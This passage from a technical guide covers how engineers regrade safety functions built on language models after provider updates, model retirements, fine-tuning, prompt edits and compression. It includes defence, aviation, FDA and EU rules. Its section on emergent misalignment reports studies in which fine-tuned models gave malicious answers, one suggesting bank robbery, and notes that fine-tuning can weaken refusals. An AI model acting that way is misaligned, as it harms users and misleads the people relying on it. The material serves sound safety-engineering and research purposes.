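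| 3 | Any change in the table above | Repeat every test of the function and recheck the affected assumptions | Roll back, or accept only the kinds of request that passed |
| 4 | New weights or tools, or a failure in the routine check | Repeat the safety-specific tests | Restrict the function |
| 5 | A new tool, permission or kind of request | Confirm that the function still cannot affect safety | Switch off the new tool or block the new use |

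The US services' 2018 guide is the source of the table's rule that all of a function's tests must be repeated when a function at index 3 or stricter changes. The rest of the table is a suggestion that a programme can adapt. At index 5, the table does not list new weights as a reason to retest, because the letter office would gain nothing from testing Larch's prose after every release.

### Pinning a version

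An integrator can pin a version by giving its exact name in every request. OpenAI gives many models both a dated name and a general name, or alias, that can point to a dated version. In *Clarification needed*, a June 2026 post on OpenAI's developer forum, a customer asked whether switching from "gpt-5-mini-2025-08-07" to the alias "gpt-5-mini" was a safe response to the dated version's retirement. OpenAI later listed both names for shutdown on 11 December, so the switch would not have been safe. An alias is a poor choice for a safety function in any case, because the provider can point it at different weights.

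Pinning the weights may not fix the provider's filters, monitors or server settings, so the morning test is still necessary. Pinning also works only until the provider retires the version. As of 18 November 2026, OpenAI promised these minimum notice periods:

| Kind of model | Minimum notice |
|---|---|
| Generally available | 6 months |
| Specialised variants and image models | 3 months |
| Previews | Much shorter, such as 2 weeks |

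Other providers may give less notice. In 2025, Anthropic's published commitment was at least 60 days for publicly released models. A programme that needs four months to test a replacement could manage with OpenAI's standard notice but not with 60 days, so it should negotiate the notice period before it starts building.

Even the six months are not guaranteed. OpenAI's *Deprecations* policy, in a copy from August 2026, allows faster retirement for safety or compliance reasons, with as much notice as is reasonably possible. On 14 October, OpenAI announced that it would shut down GPT-4.1 and the remaining versions of GPT-4o on 14 January, three months later. Its list gives no reason for the shorter period.

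The recommended replacement can also change during the notice period. OpenAI recommended GPT-5.5 when it announced GPT-5's retirement in June 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol by August, and GPT-6.1 Sol by November, with less than a month left before the shutdown. An integrator that had spent the summer testing GPT-5.5 could still use it, since OpenAI had set no date for removing it from the API, but would probably have to switch again sooner than if it had chosen a newer model. For a preview model used in cybersecurity, OpenAI's recommended replacement is "The most capable cyber model available to you", so integrators can't start testing until they know which model that is.

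A provider may also retire a model from one product and keep it in another. According to ThaiCERT, paying ChatGPT users were to lose o3, an older OpenAI model, on 26 August 2026, but software could still use it through the programming interface until 11 December. If a programme's testers worked in ChatGPT while its software used the interface, the testers would lose access about 15 weeks before the software did.

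OpenAI is also shutting down its platform for running evaluations and its store of reusable prompts on 30 November 2026. An integrator might rely on these services when a model changes, so it should keep its own copies of the test orders, the correct answers and the prompts on computers it controls.

These retirements make testing a permanent cost. The version of GPT-5 dated August 2025 will have lasted 16 months, and at that rate a depot that operates for 30 years would go through more than 20 versions. If the depot cannot afford to repeat its tests that often, it should choose conventional software at the start. It could instead run a model with downloadable weights, which no provider can retire, or ask about dedicated capacity, which OpenAI offers some customers after a shutdown. Either option would let the depot keep the same version for longer, but any faults in that version would remain.

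### Change control in defence, aviation and medicine

Under MIL-STD-882E, the Department of Defense requires safety work to continue after a system enters service. The programme office must consider changes in software, hardware, interfaces, users and missions, and have procedures for telling its risk staff about them. The standard suggests including those staff in configuration control. If a change reveals a new hazard or a higher risk, an official with the right authority must accept the revised risk.

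A provider's update does not automatically go through the integrator's configuration control. If the depot pins the model version, someone there has to edit the version name before version 5 can read an order, and the depot can treat that edit as a formal change proposal. In the department's optional task for reviewing such proposals, the contractor looks for new or altered hazards. The task also covers temporary changes, so an emergency rollback needs a review too. The older version may not work properly with a prompt that engineers have since rewritten for the new one. The task is binding only if the contract includes it, so a buyer of any system that uses a closed model would be wise to include it.

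The department also requires the contractor to hand over the system configuration that supports each risk acceptance, so that the government can keep it for the life of the system. With a closed model, the depot cannot keep the full configuration without the provider's help, because it has the version name, prompts, settings and recorded answers but not the weights. If the provider removes version 4 in January and a fire occurs in March, investigators cannot run that version again to see what it would have done. A contract could require the provider to archive retired weights and run them on request after an accident.

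In aviation, engineers carry out a change-impact analysis before they modify approved software. They trace the change through the requirements, design and code, and examine its effects on timing, memory, data flow and connections to other systems. The result determines which tests they repeat and helps them decide whether the change is major or minor. This can save a lot of work. For example, if engineers can show that a new display colour cannot affect the fuel calculation, they do not have to retest that calculation.

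For a language model, the analysis cannot go past the weights, because nobody can trace how a change to them affects particular answers. Further training that improves Larch's French could also alter how it reads English tank numbers, so the depot must assume that new weights affect every answer. The depot can still analyse timing and interfaces in the usual way and show that the float switch works the same with either version.

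The US Food and Drug Administration lets makers of AI-enabled medical devices get some changes approved in advance. The maker submits a predetermined change control plan, which describes the planned changes, the methods for developing and testing them, and their likely benefits and risks. If the agency authorises the plan, the maker can carry out those changes without submitting a new application for each one.

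This approach would suit a provider that retrains a narrow model on new data once a year. It fits a general-purpose model less well, because the integrator does not know what the provider will change. A plan to replace Larch with an unspecified successor would probably be too vague for a regulator. The depot could still use part of this approach by agreeing the tests and pass marks with its risk official before version 5 is released. That would prevent anyone from lowering the standard later because the old version was about to be withdrawn. The official would still have to approve the result.

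### What evidence carries over from the older version

Some evidence does not depend on the model. The depot can keep its hazard analysis, its interlock tests, its tests of the unit conversion software and its operational profile, as long as the update changes nothing they rely on. It can also reuse its 2,995 test orders. Most of the work was writing down the correct valves for each order, so rerunning the orders on version 5 should take fairly little effort. But if engineers adjust the prompt until version 5 passes these orders, the results no longer predict how it will handle new ones. The depot should therefore set aside some orders that nobody uses to adjust the prompt.

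It is harder to judge whether version 4's good record is evidence about version 5. Suppose depot A is 95% confident that version 4 fails on fewer than one order in 1,000, and its engineer is 90% confident that version 5 is no worse. The first belief has a 5% chance of being wrong and the second a 10% chance, so the probability that both are right is at least 85%. The depot could use this figure to decide whether a short trial is reasonable, but the figure is below the 95% the depot required for version 4. It also depends on the engineer's confidence in the update, which may be based on little more than the provider's announcement.

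Zhao cites earlier statistical work on this problem, including a 2020 paper he wrote with Littlewood, Salako and Strigini about replacing software with a version that engineers believe is better. The paper warns that starting with the old version's estimate and updating it with new test results can be too optimistic, even if an engineer is certain that the new version is better.

A simplified example shows why. Suppose the engineer thinks version 4 is equally likely to have no dangerous fault or to have one that causes a failure on one order in 100. Version 5 is certainly no worse, so the engineer starts with the same two possibilities and runs 1,000 independent tests, all of which pass. If version 5 had the fault, the probability of passing every test would be 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.00004. The engineer concludes that the chance of a remaining fault is about one in 23,000.

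But the update may have made the fault rarer instead of removing it, so that version 5 would fail on one order in 1,000. The tests would miss such a fault with probability 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.37, and the chance that it remains is 0.37 ÷ (1 + 0.37), or 27%. The engineer's estimate of the average failure probability would then be about 600 times too low. Version 5 is better than version 4, but any remaining fault is harder to find, and the engineer's calculation didn't account for that.

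The safest course is therefore to test version 5 as if it were new and use version 4's record for smaller decisions, such as which kinds of order to test first. If the depot wants to combine the two sets of evidence, it needs a statistician who can allow for faults that have become rarer.

### The gap in US acquisition policy

Lugo and Davis found gaps in the US guidance on falling performance and retraining, so a programme office will find few firm triggers in official instructions for regrading an updated model. They warn that an office may treat a major model change as an ordinary software update and skip the checks it needs. Their findings rely on one analyst's reading of the policies, and another analyst might have judged some points differently.

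According to Lugo and Davis, the White House memorandum M-25-22 supports contract terms on continued testing, returning to an earlier version, and performance standards that a new version must meet before deployment. It also recommends test data that the agency controls and that represents real conditions. But it sets no threshold for deciding when a model's performance has drifted too far.

The guidance is also weak on traceability, because it does not clearly require a record that links each release to its data, training settings, weights, supporting software and final configuration. Without one, an office might not be able to tell whether a failure came from an attack on the code, corrupted training data or a component from another supplier, or which earlier configuration was safe to restore. Lugo and Davis found that normal configuration management was enough for ordinary software, such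 as a flight planner.

They recommend that each AI programme's support plan define what triggers monitoring, retraining, rollback and a new authorisation. The depot could put its decision table straight into such a plan. However, only the provider can retrain a closed model, so the depot would have to restrict Larch or replace it.

The U.S. Senate's *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026* (2026), a bill that Senator Kirsten Gillibrand introduced in June, proposes a narrower reporting duty. It would require certain AI contractors to tell the Department of Defense within 72 hours if they discover tampering with system prompts, safety filters or update mechanisms, and to report seriously concerning model behaviour that they had not disclosed before within seven days.

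The bill would require a report after an attack or a dangerous discovery, but a routine update authorised by the provider would not by itself require one. The reports would go to senior officials and the contracting officer, but the bill does not list the safety engineers who would have to rerun the tests. A programme can address both gaps in its own contract by requiring notice of every change to the weights, instructions, filters, context handling and tools, and by naming the engineer who must receive the notice.

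## Regrading after fine-tuning

An integrator can also change a model's weights itself by fine-tuning, which means continuing the model's training on new examples. Suppose the technicians' workshop has 6,000 old questions with answers from its engineers. Fine-tuning Larch on these would make it more likely to answer new questions in the same way. Because fine-tuning adjusts existing weights, it needs far less data and computation than the original training. An integrator can do it on its own computers if the weights are downloadable. Some providers also offer it as a service and keep the weights themselves.

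Fine-tuning moves some of the responsibility to the workshop, which has supplied part of the model, including any mistakes in its 6,000 answers. The provider's system card describes weights that the workshop no longer uses. Hacker and Holweg, in *The regulation of fine-tuning*, treat the output of a customised model as a joint product of provider and customer. They recommend keeping a copy of the base model (the model before the customer's changes) and giving both versions the same input. If only the tuned version fails, the fault probably came from the customer's changes.

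### Early findings on refusals

Providers train their models to refuse harmful requests, and further training can weaken this behaviour. *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (Qi et al., 2023) showed that this could happen even when the customer meant no harm and used ordinary datasets, although such data did less damage than harmful data. The models that customers could fine-tune at the time, including GPT-3.5 Turbo and Meta's Llama models, are now old.

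The size of the effect is hard to measure. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues, 2025) reports surprisingly large differences in safety results after seemingly trivial changes to the fine-tuning set-up. If the workshop trains Larch twice on the same data, good results from the first copy are therefore weak evidence about the second.

### Emergent misalignment

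In 2025, Betley and colleagues found that narrow training could change a model's behaviour on unrelated subjects. They fine-tuned GPT-4o and other models on 6,000 requests for code, each with an answer that contained a security flaw. The tuned models wrote insecure code, as expected, but some also gave malicious answers to questions that weren't about code. The researchers called this emergent misalignment.

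*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) describes two controls from the experiment. Training on secure code did not cause the effect, and neither did training on insecure code presented as educational. Insecure code alone was therefore not enough to cause it, and the apparent reason for writing the code seems to have mattered too.

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, repeated the experiment at OpenAI and extended it to advice in eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance. For each field they generated 6,000 questions, each with a correct, an obviously wrong and a subtly wrong answer. They trained copies of GPT-4o on each kind of answer, then asked the copies 44 questions that might bring out malicious, illegal or unethical responses.

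The copies trained on wrong answers became misaligned in every field, while those trained on correct answers did not. One copy, trained on bad car maintenance advice, suggested that a user who needed money quickly rob a bank. Subtly wrong answers caused slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong ones, so someone who only skims the training data could miss the more harmful errors.

Wang and colleagues also looked for a cause inside the model. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that separates a model's internal activity into patterns that people can try to interpret. One pattern responded most strongly to quotations from morally questionable characters. Strengthening it in the original GPT-4o produced misaligned answers, and suppressing it in the fine-tuned copies reduced misalignment. The researchers suggest that a model learns many kinds of character from its original training text,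 and that training on bad advice strengthens a character who would give such advice and also behave badly in other ways.

A training set that is only partly wrong can have this effect. In mixed sets of 6,000 examples, misalignment appeared when 25% of the health answers were subtly wrong, or when 75% of the code was insecure. At 5%, the internal pattern was already more active, although the model scored 0% on the misalignment test. A behaviour test may therefore miss a change that has already begun.

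Retraining on correct data can reverse much of the damage. After 35 training steps on secure code, a misaligned copy of GPT-4o gave misaligned answers 0.1% of the time. Correct health advice reduced the figure to 0.5%, but the copy retrained on it was still more likely to write insecure code than the copy retrained on secure code. Similarly, a workshop assistant retrained on correct data from another field might stop recommending bank robbery but still give wrong torque settings.

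Later studies differ on how easily the effect appears. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026) tested OLMo 3 7B, a small model. Before fine-tuning, more than 95% of the model's answers were aligned. After it was trained on wrong advice about cars, careers or education, more than 40% were misaligned. The rate of misalignment varied greatly between questions and was generally highest on those about safety and harm.

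By contrast, *Activation Oracles* (2025) trained two other small models on three kinds of bad advice, and only one of the six combinations showed significant misalignment, at 18%. The researchers concluded that the ordinary chat data they had included in the training suppressed misalignment. Wang and colleagues also found less misalignment after training on natural, human-written data. With that data, broad misalignment appeared only if the fine-tuned model had become slightly incoherent or the original model was already slightly misaligned.

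The workshop could accidentally teach Larch wrong torques. If engineers wrote 1,500 of the 6,000 answers from a manual that the manufacturer later withdrew, 25% of the training set might be subtly wrong. Nobody has shown that honest, outdated answers have the same broad effect as the artificial ones in these experiments, but the risk of teaching Larch wrong torques is reason enough to remove them.

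### Better at one depot, worse at another

An integrator usually fine-tunes a model to make it better at a job, so a fair assessment has to count the benefits as well. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026) argues that research on safety after fine-tuning often neglects how well the model does its task. The study measured both safety and task performance, and found that conclusions about the effects of fine-tuning could depend on which safety test was used and which evaluator scored the answers. Safety tests like these mostly concern harmful requests, so they don't measure whether a fuel depot's model will read orders more reliably after fine-tuning.

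Each depot has to measure how well a fine-tuned model handles its own orders. Suppose depot B, which receives many unusual orders, fine-tunes Larch on past orders in rare formats. The tuned model reads rare formats much better but makes more mistakes on routine orders. Depot A, where 98% of orders are routine, then asks for a copy.

| | Failure probability before fine-tuning | After |
|---|---|---|
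| Routine orders | 0.0001 | 0.001 |
| Orders that need a unit conversion | 0.01 | 0.004 |
| Orders in rare formats | 0.1 | 0.02 |
| All orders at depot B | 0.0076 | 0.0027 |
| All orders at depot A | 0.0003 | 0.0011 |

Fine-tuning prevents nearly two-thirds of the failures at depot B. But at depot A it more than triples the failure rate, taking it above the depot's limit of one in 1,000. Depot A should keep the original model, even though the tuned one would score better on a test of difficult orders.

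### The European Commission's one-third rule

Under the EU's AI Act, a company that modifies a general-purpose model may become the provider of the modified model. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) say this happens only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission treats the use of more than a third of the original model's training computation as an indicator of such a change.

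For a model trained with 5 × 10²⁵ operations, the threshold is about 1.7 × 10²⁵ operations. That is nearly 17,000 times the compute of a fine-tune that uses 10²¹ operations, so such a fine-tune falls below the threshold however much it changes the model's behaviour.

Training computation is usually estimated as six operations per weight for each token. The original training and the fine-tuning use the same number of weights, so a modifier crosses the rule's threshold by training on more than a third as many tokens as the provider did. Larch's provider used 15 trillion tokens, which puts the threshold at 5 trillion. If the workshop's 6,000 examples average 500 tokens each and the training goes through them three times, the total is 9 million tokens, less than one five-hundred-thousandth of the threshold. Fine-tuning on 6,000 examples was nevertheless enough to make GPT-4o broadly misaligned.

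If an integrator does not know and cannot estimate how much computation the provider used, the threshold is about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations for a model with systemic risk and 3.3 × 10²² for any other general-purpose model.

The Commission uses computation because providers can estimate it fairly easily and because a modification this large will probably change the model in ways that matter to regulators and integrators. It also expects that the original provider could not reasonably foresee how such a modification would change the systemic risk. The threshold is relative because training a larger model on the same data takes more computation, so a fixed threshold would treat people who modify large and small models differently.

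The European Commission's *General FAQ* adds that the threshold is high so that most companies can build on existing models without excessive paperwork. A company that crosses it generally has to document only its own changes and training data, although the heavier duties also apply if the original model poses a systemic risk. The Commission accepts that few modifications may reach the threshold now, but expects more to reach it as companies use more computation. The guidelines are not binding, and each case needs its own assessment.

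Critics object that computation is a poor measure of how much risk a modification adds. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (2025), published before the guidelines, warned that a threshold of this kind would miss small fine-tunes that remove a model's safeguards. The threshold would also be somewhat arbitrary, and companies could stop training just below it. Hacker and Holweg add that some changes, such as a new prompt, may use no training computation at all. In another of their examples, a company uses hate speech to fine-tune a model with systemic risk. If the company did not count as a provider, nobody would have a duty to assess the more dangerous model.

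Hacker and Holweg, responding to a draft with the same one-third line, propose keeping it but adding a short analysis of what could go wrong. A company would become a provider if it crossed the line or if the analysis found major risks from the modification. This test would catch the hate speech model, but although companies can calculate whether they have crossed the line, they might disagree about what counts as a major risk.

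The one-third rule is a defensible way to decide who must write a model provider's documents, since the workshop would make nobody safer by publishing a summary of its training data. But an engineer should never use the rule to decide whether a safety function needs new tests.

### A procedure for regrading a tuned model

Fine-tuning, like a provider's update, seldom changes the index directly, but it makes the old test results out of date. The integrator can check more after fine-tuning than after a provider's update because it knows exactly what data went into the change.

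1. Register the tuned model as a new component. Give it its own name and record the base version, the training examples and the training settings. It starts with no test results of its own. Keep the base model available for comparison and as a fallback.

2. Check the training answers against their source. If 5% of the workshop's examples were wrong, a random sample of 60 would have a 95% chance of including at least one of them. The person who checks should look up each value in the current manual, because subtle errors look plausible.

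3. Compare both models on the functions in use. Give them the same questions, in the proportions that real users ask them, and examine which answers changed as well as how many were wrong. None of the test questions should appear in the training set, since the tuned model may have memorised the answers.

4. Test neighbouring tasks. A model that has learned the torque settings for one aircraft may give them for another, or become worse at converting units. The test should also include open questions about other subjects, such as the 44 in the misalignment experiments. A handful of spot checks could easily miss a problem that shows up on only some questions.

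5. Test refusals in both directions. The model should still decline dangerous requests, and it should still answer the ones that the system depends on. It should also admit when it has no answer. If all 6,000 training answers contain a torque setting, the examples never show Larch saying that a bolt is missing from the manual, and it may learn to give a number every time.

6. Recheck every assumption that came from the provider. These include the limits and error patterns in the system card, the provider's filters, and the usage policy, which may restrict fine-tuning. The workshop also has to repeat its trial of the inspectors with the tuned model's own mistakes, as it would after a provider's update.

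7. Decide on the grade and the evidence for the exact copy that will enter service. If someone runs the training again, even with the same data, the new copy needs the same tests.

The workshop can now trace each training example to a manual and a safety requirement, and explain why it chose those examples, which was impossible with a closed model. This would be useful evidence at index 2, but it covers only what the workshop added. Nobody has analysed the design of the rest of Larch, so an official still has to accept a serious risk.

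When the provider replaces Larch 4 with Larch 5, the workshop has to fine-tune the new version and repeat all seven steps. It should first test Larch 5 without fine-tuning. If the new version is already good enough, the workshop can skip fine-tuning, which is a recurring expense and a source of faults.

### Prompts, documents, compression and tools

An integrator can change a model's behaviour in several other ways, some of which leave the weights alone.

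| Change | Effect on the grade | Evidence that expires |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | Usually none directly | All tests of the model's answers, including the provider's |
| Compression | Usually none directly | The same, and timing tests |
| Settings, such as how random the answers are | Usually none | Measured failure rates |
| Prompt | Stricter if the prompt gives the model a more critical function | Tests with the old prompt |
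| Retrieval data | Stricter if new documents bring in a more dangerous subject | Tests of answers that could draw on the changed documents |
| New tool | Stricter if the tool gives the model more authority over equipment | The list of permissions, and every claim that depends on it |

Compression makes a model small enough for cheaper computers, often by storing each weight less precisely. Larch's 400 billion weights take up 800 gigabytes at 16 bits each and 200 gigabytes at 4 bits. The rounding affects nearly every calculation, so the compressed model may give a different answer when the original's top two candidates scored almost equally, even though people may call it the same model. An integrator that tests the full model in an office and installs a compressed copy in a vehicle has no test results for the copy it uses.

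Prompts are easy to edit, so staff may not think of an edit as a safety change. Suppose the fuel depot's prompt asks Larch to suggest which order the operator should handle first, a function with an index of 3. Someone adds a line that asks Larch to name the valve as well, and the operators start to rely on it. The index is now 2 or 1, depending on what else could stop a spill. An edit requires new tests even if it adds no function, because redundant wording alone can make answers much worse, according to research that Hacker and Holweg cite.

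In retrieval, ordinary software finds relevant documents and gives them to the model with each question. An assistant that covers only cabin fittings might have an index of 4. Adding the rotor manual to its documents makes the worst possible mishap catastrophic, so the index becomes 2 or stricter, even though the model and its prompt have not changed.

Hacker and Holweg describe a maintenance assistant that endangers workers because it relies on outdated records. They point out that a test may miss this if its correct answers come from the same records, because the model then passes by repeating the error. The workshop should therefore take its test answers from the manufacturer's current manual. Hacker and Holweg see such a mistake as a fault in the system, which liability law and the rules for high-risk systems already address, so they would not treat the workshop as a model provider.

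If a better prompt or an up-to-date set of documents solves the problem, the integrator should usually choose that over fine-tuning. An engineer can read a prompt, compare it with the previous one and restore the old text in a minute, and the provider's test results still apply to the weights. Fine-tuning is worth the extra work if it brings a large gain on the integrator's own tests that the simpler changes cannot match.

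Integrators should also avoid making several changes at once. If the workshop fine-tunes Larch, compresses it and replaces the manual in the same week, and wrong torques then appear, a comparison with the original model would not show which change caused them.
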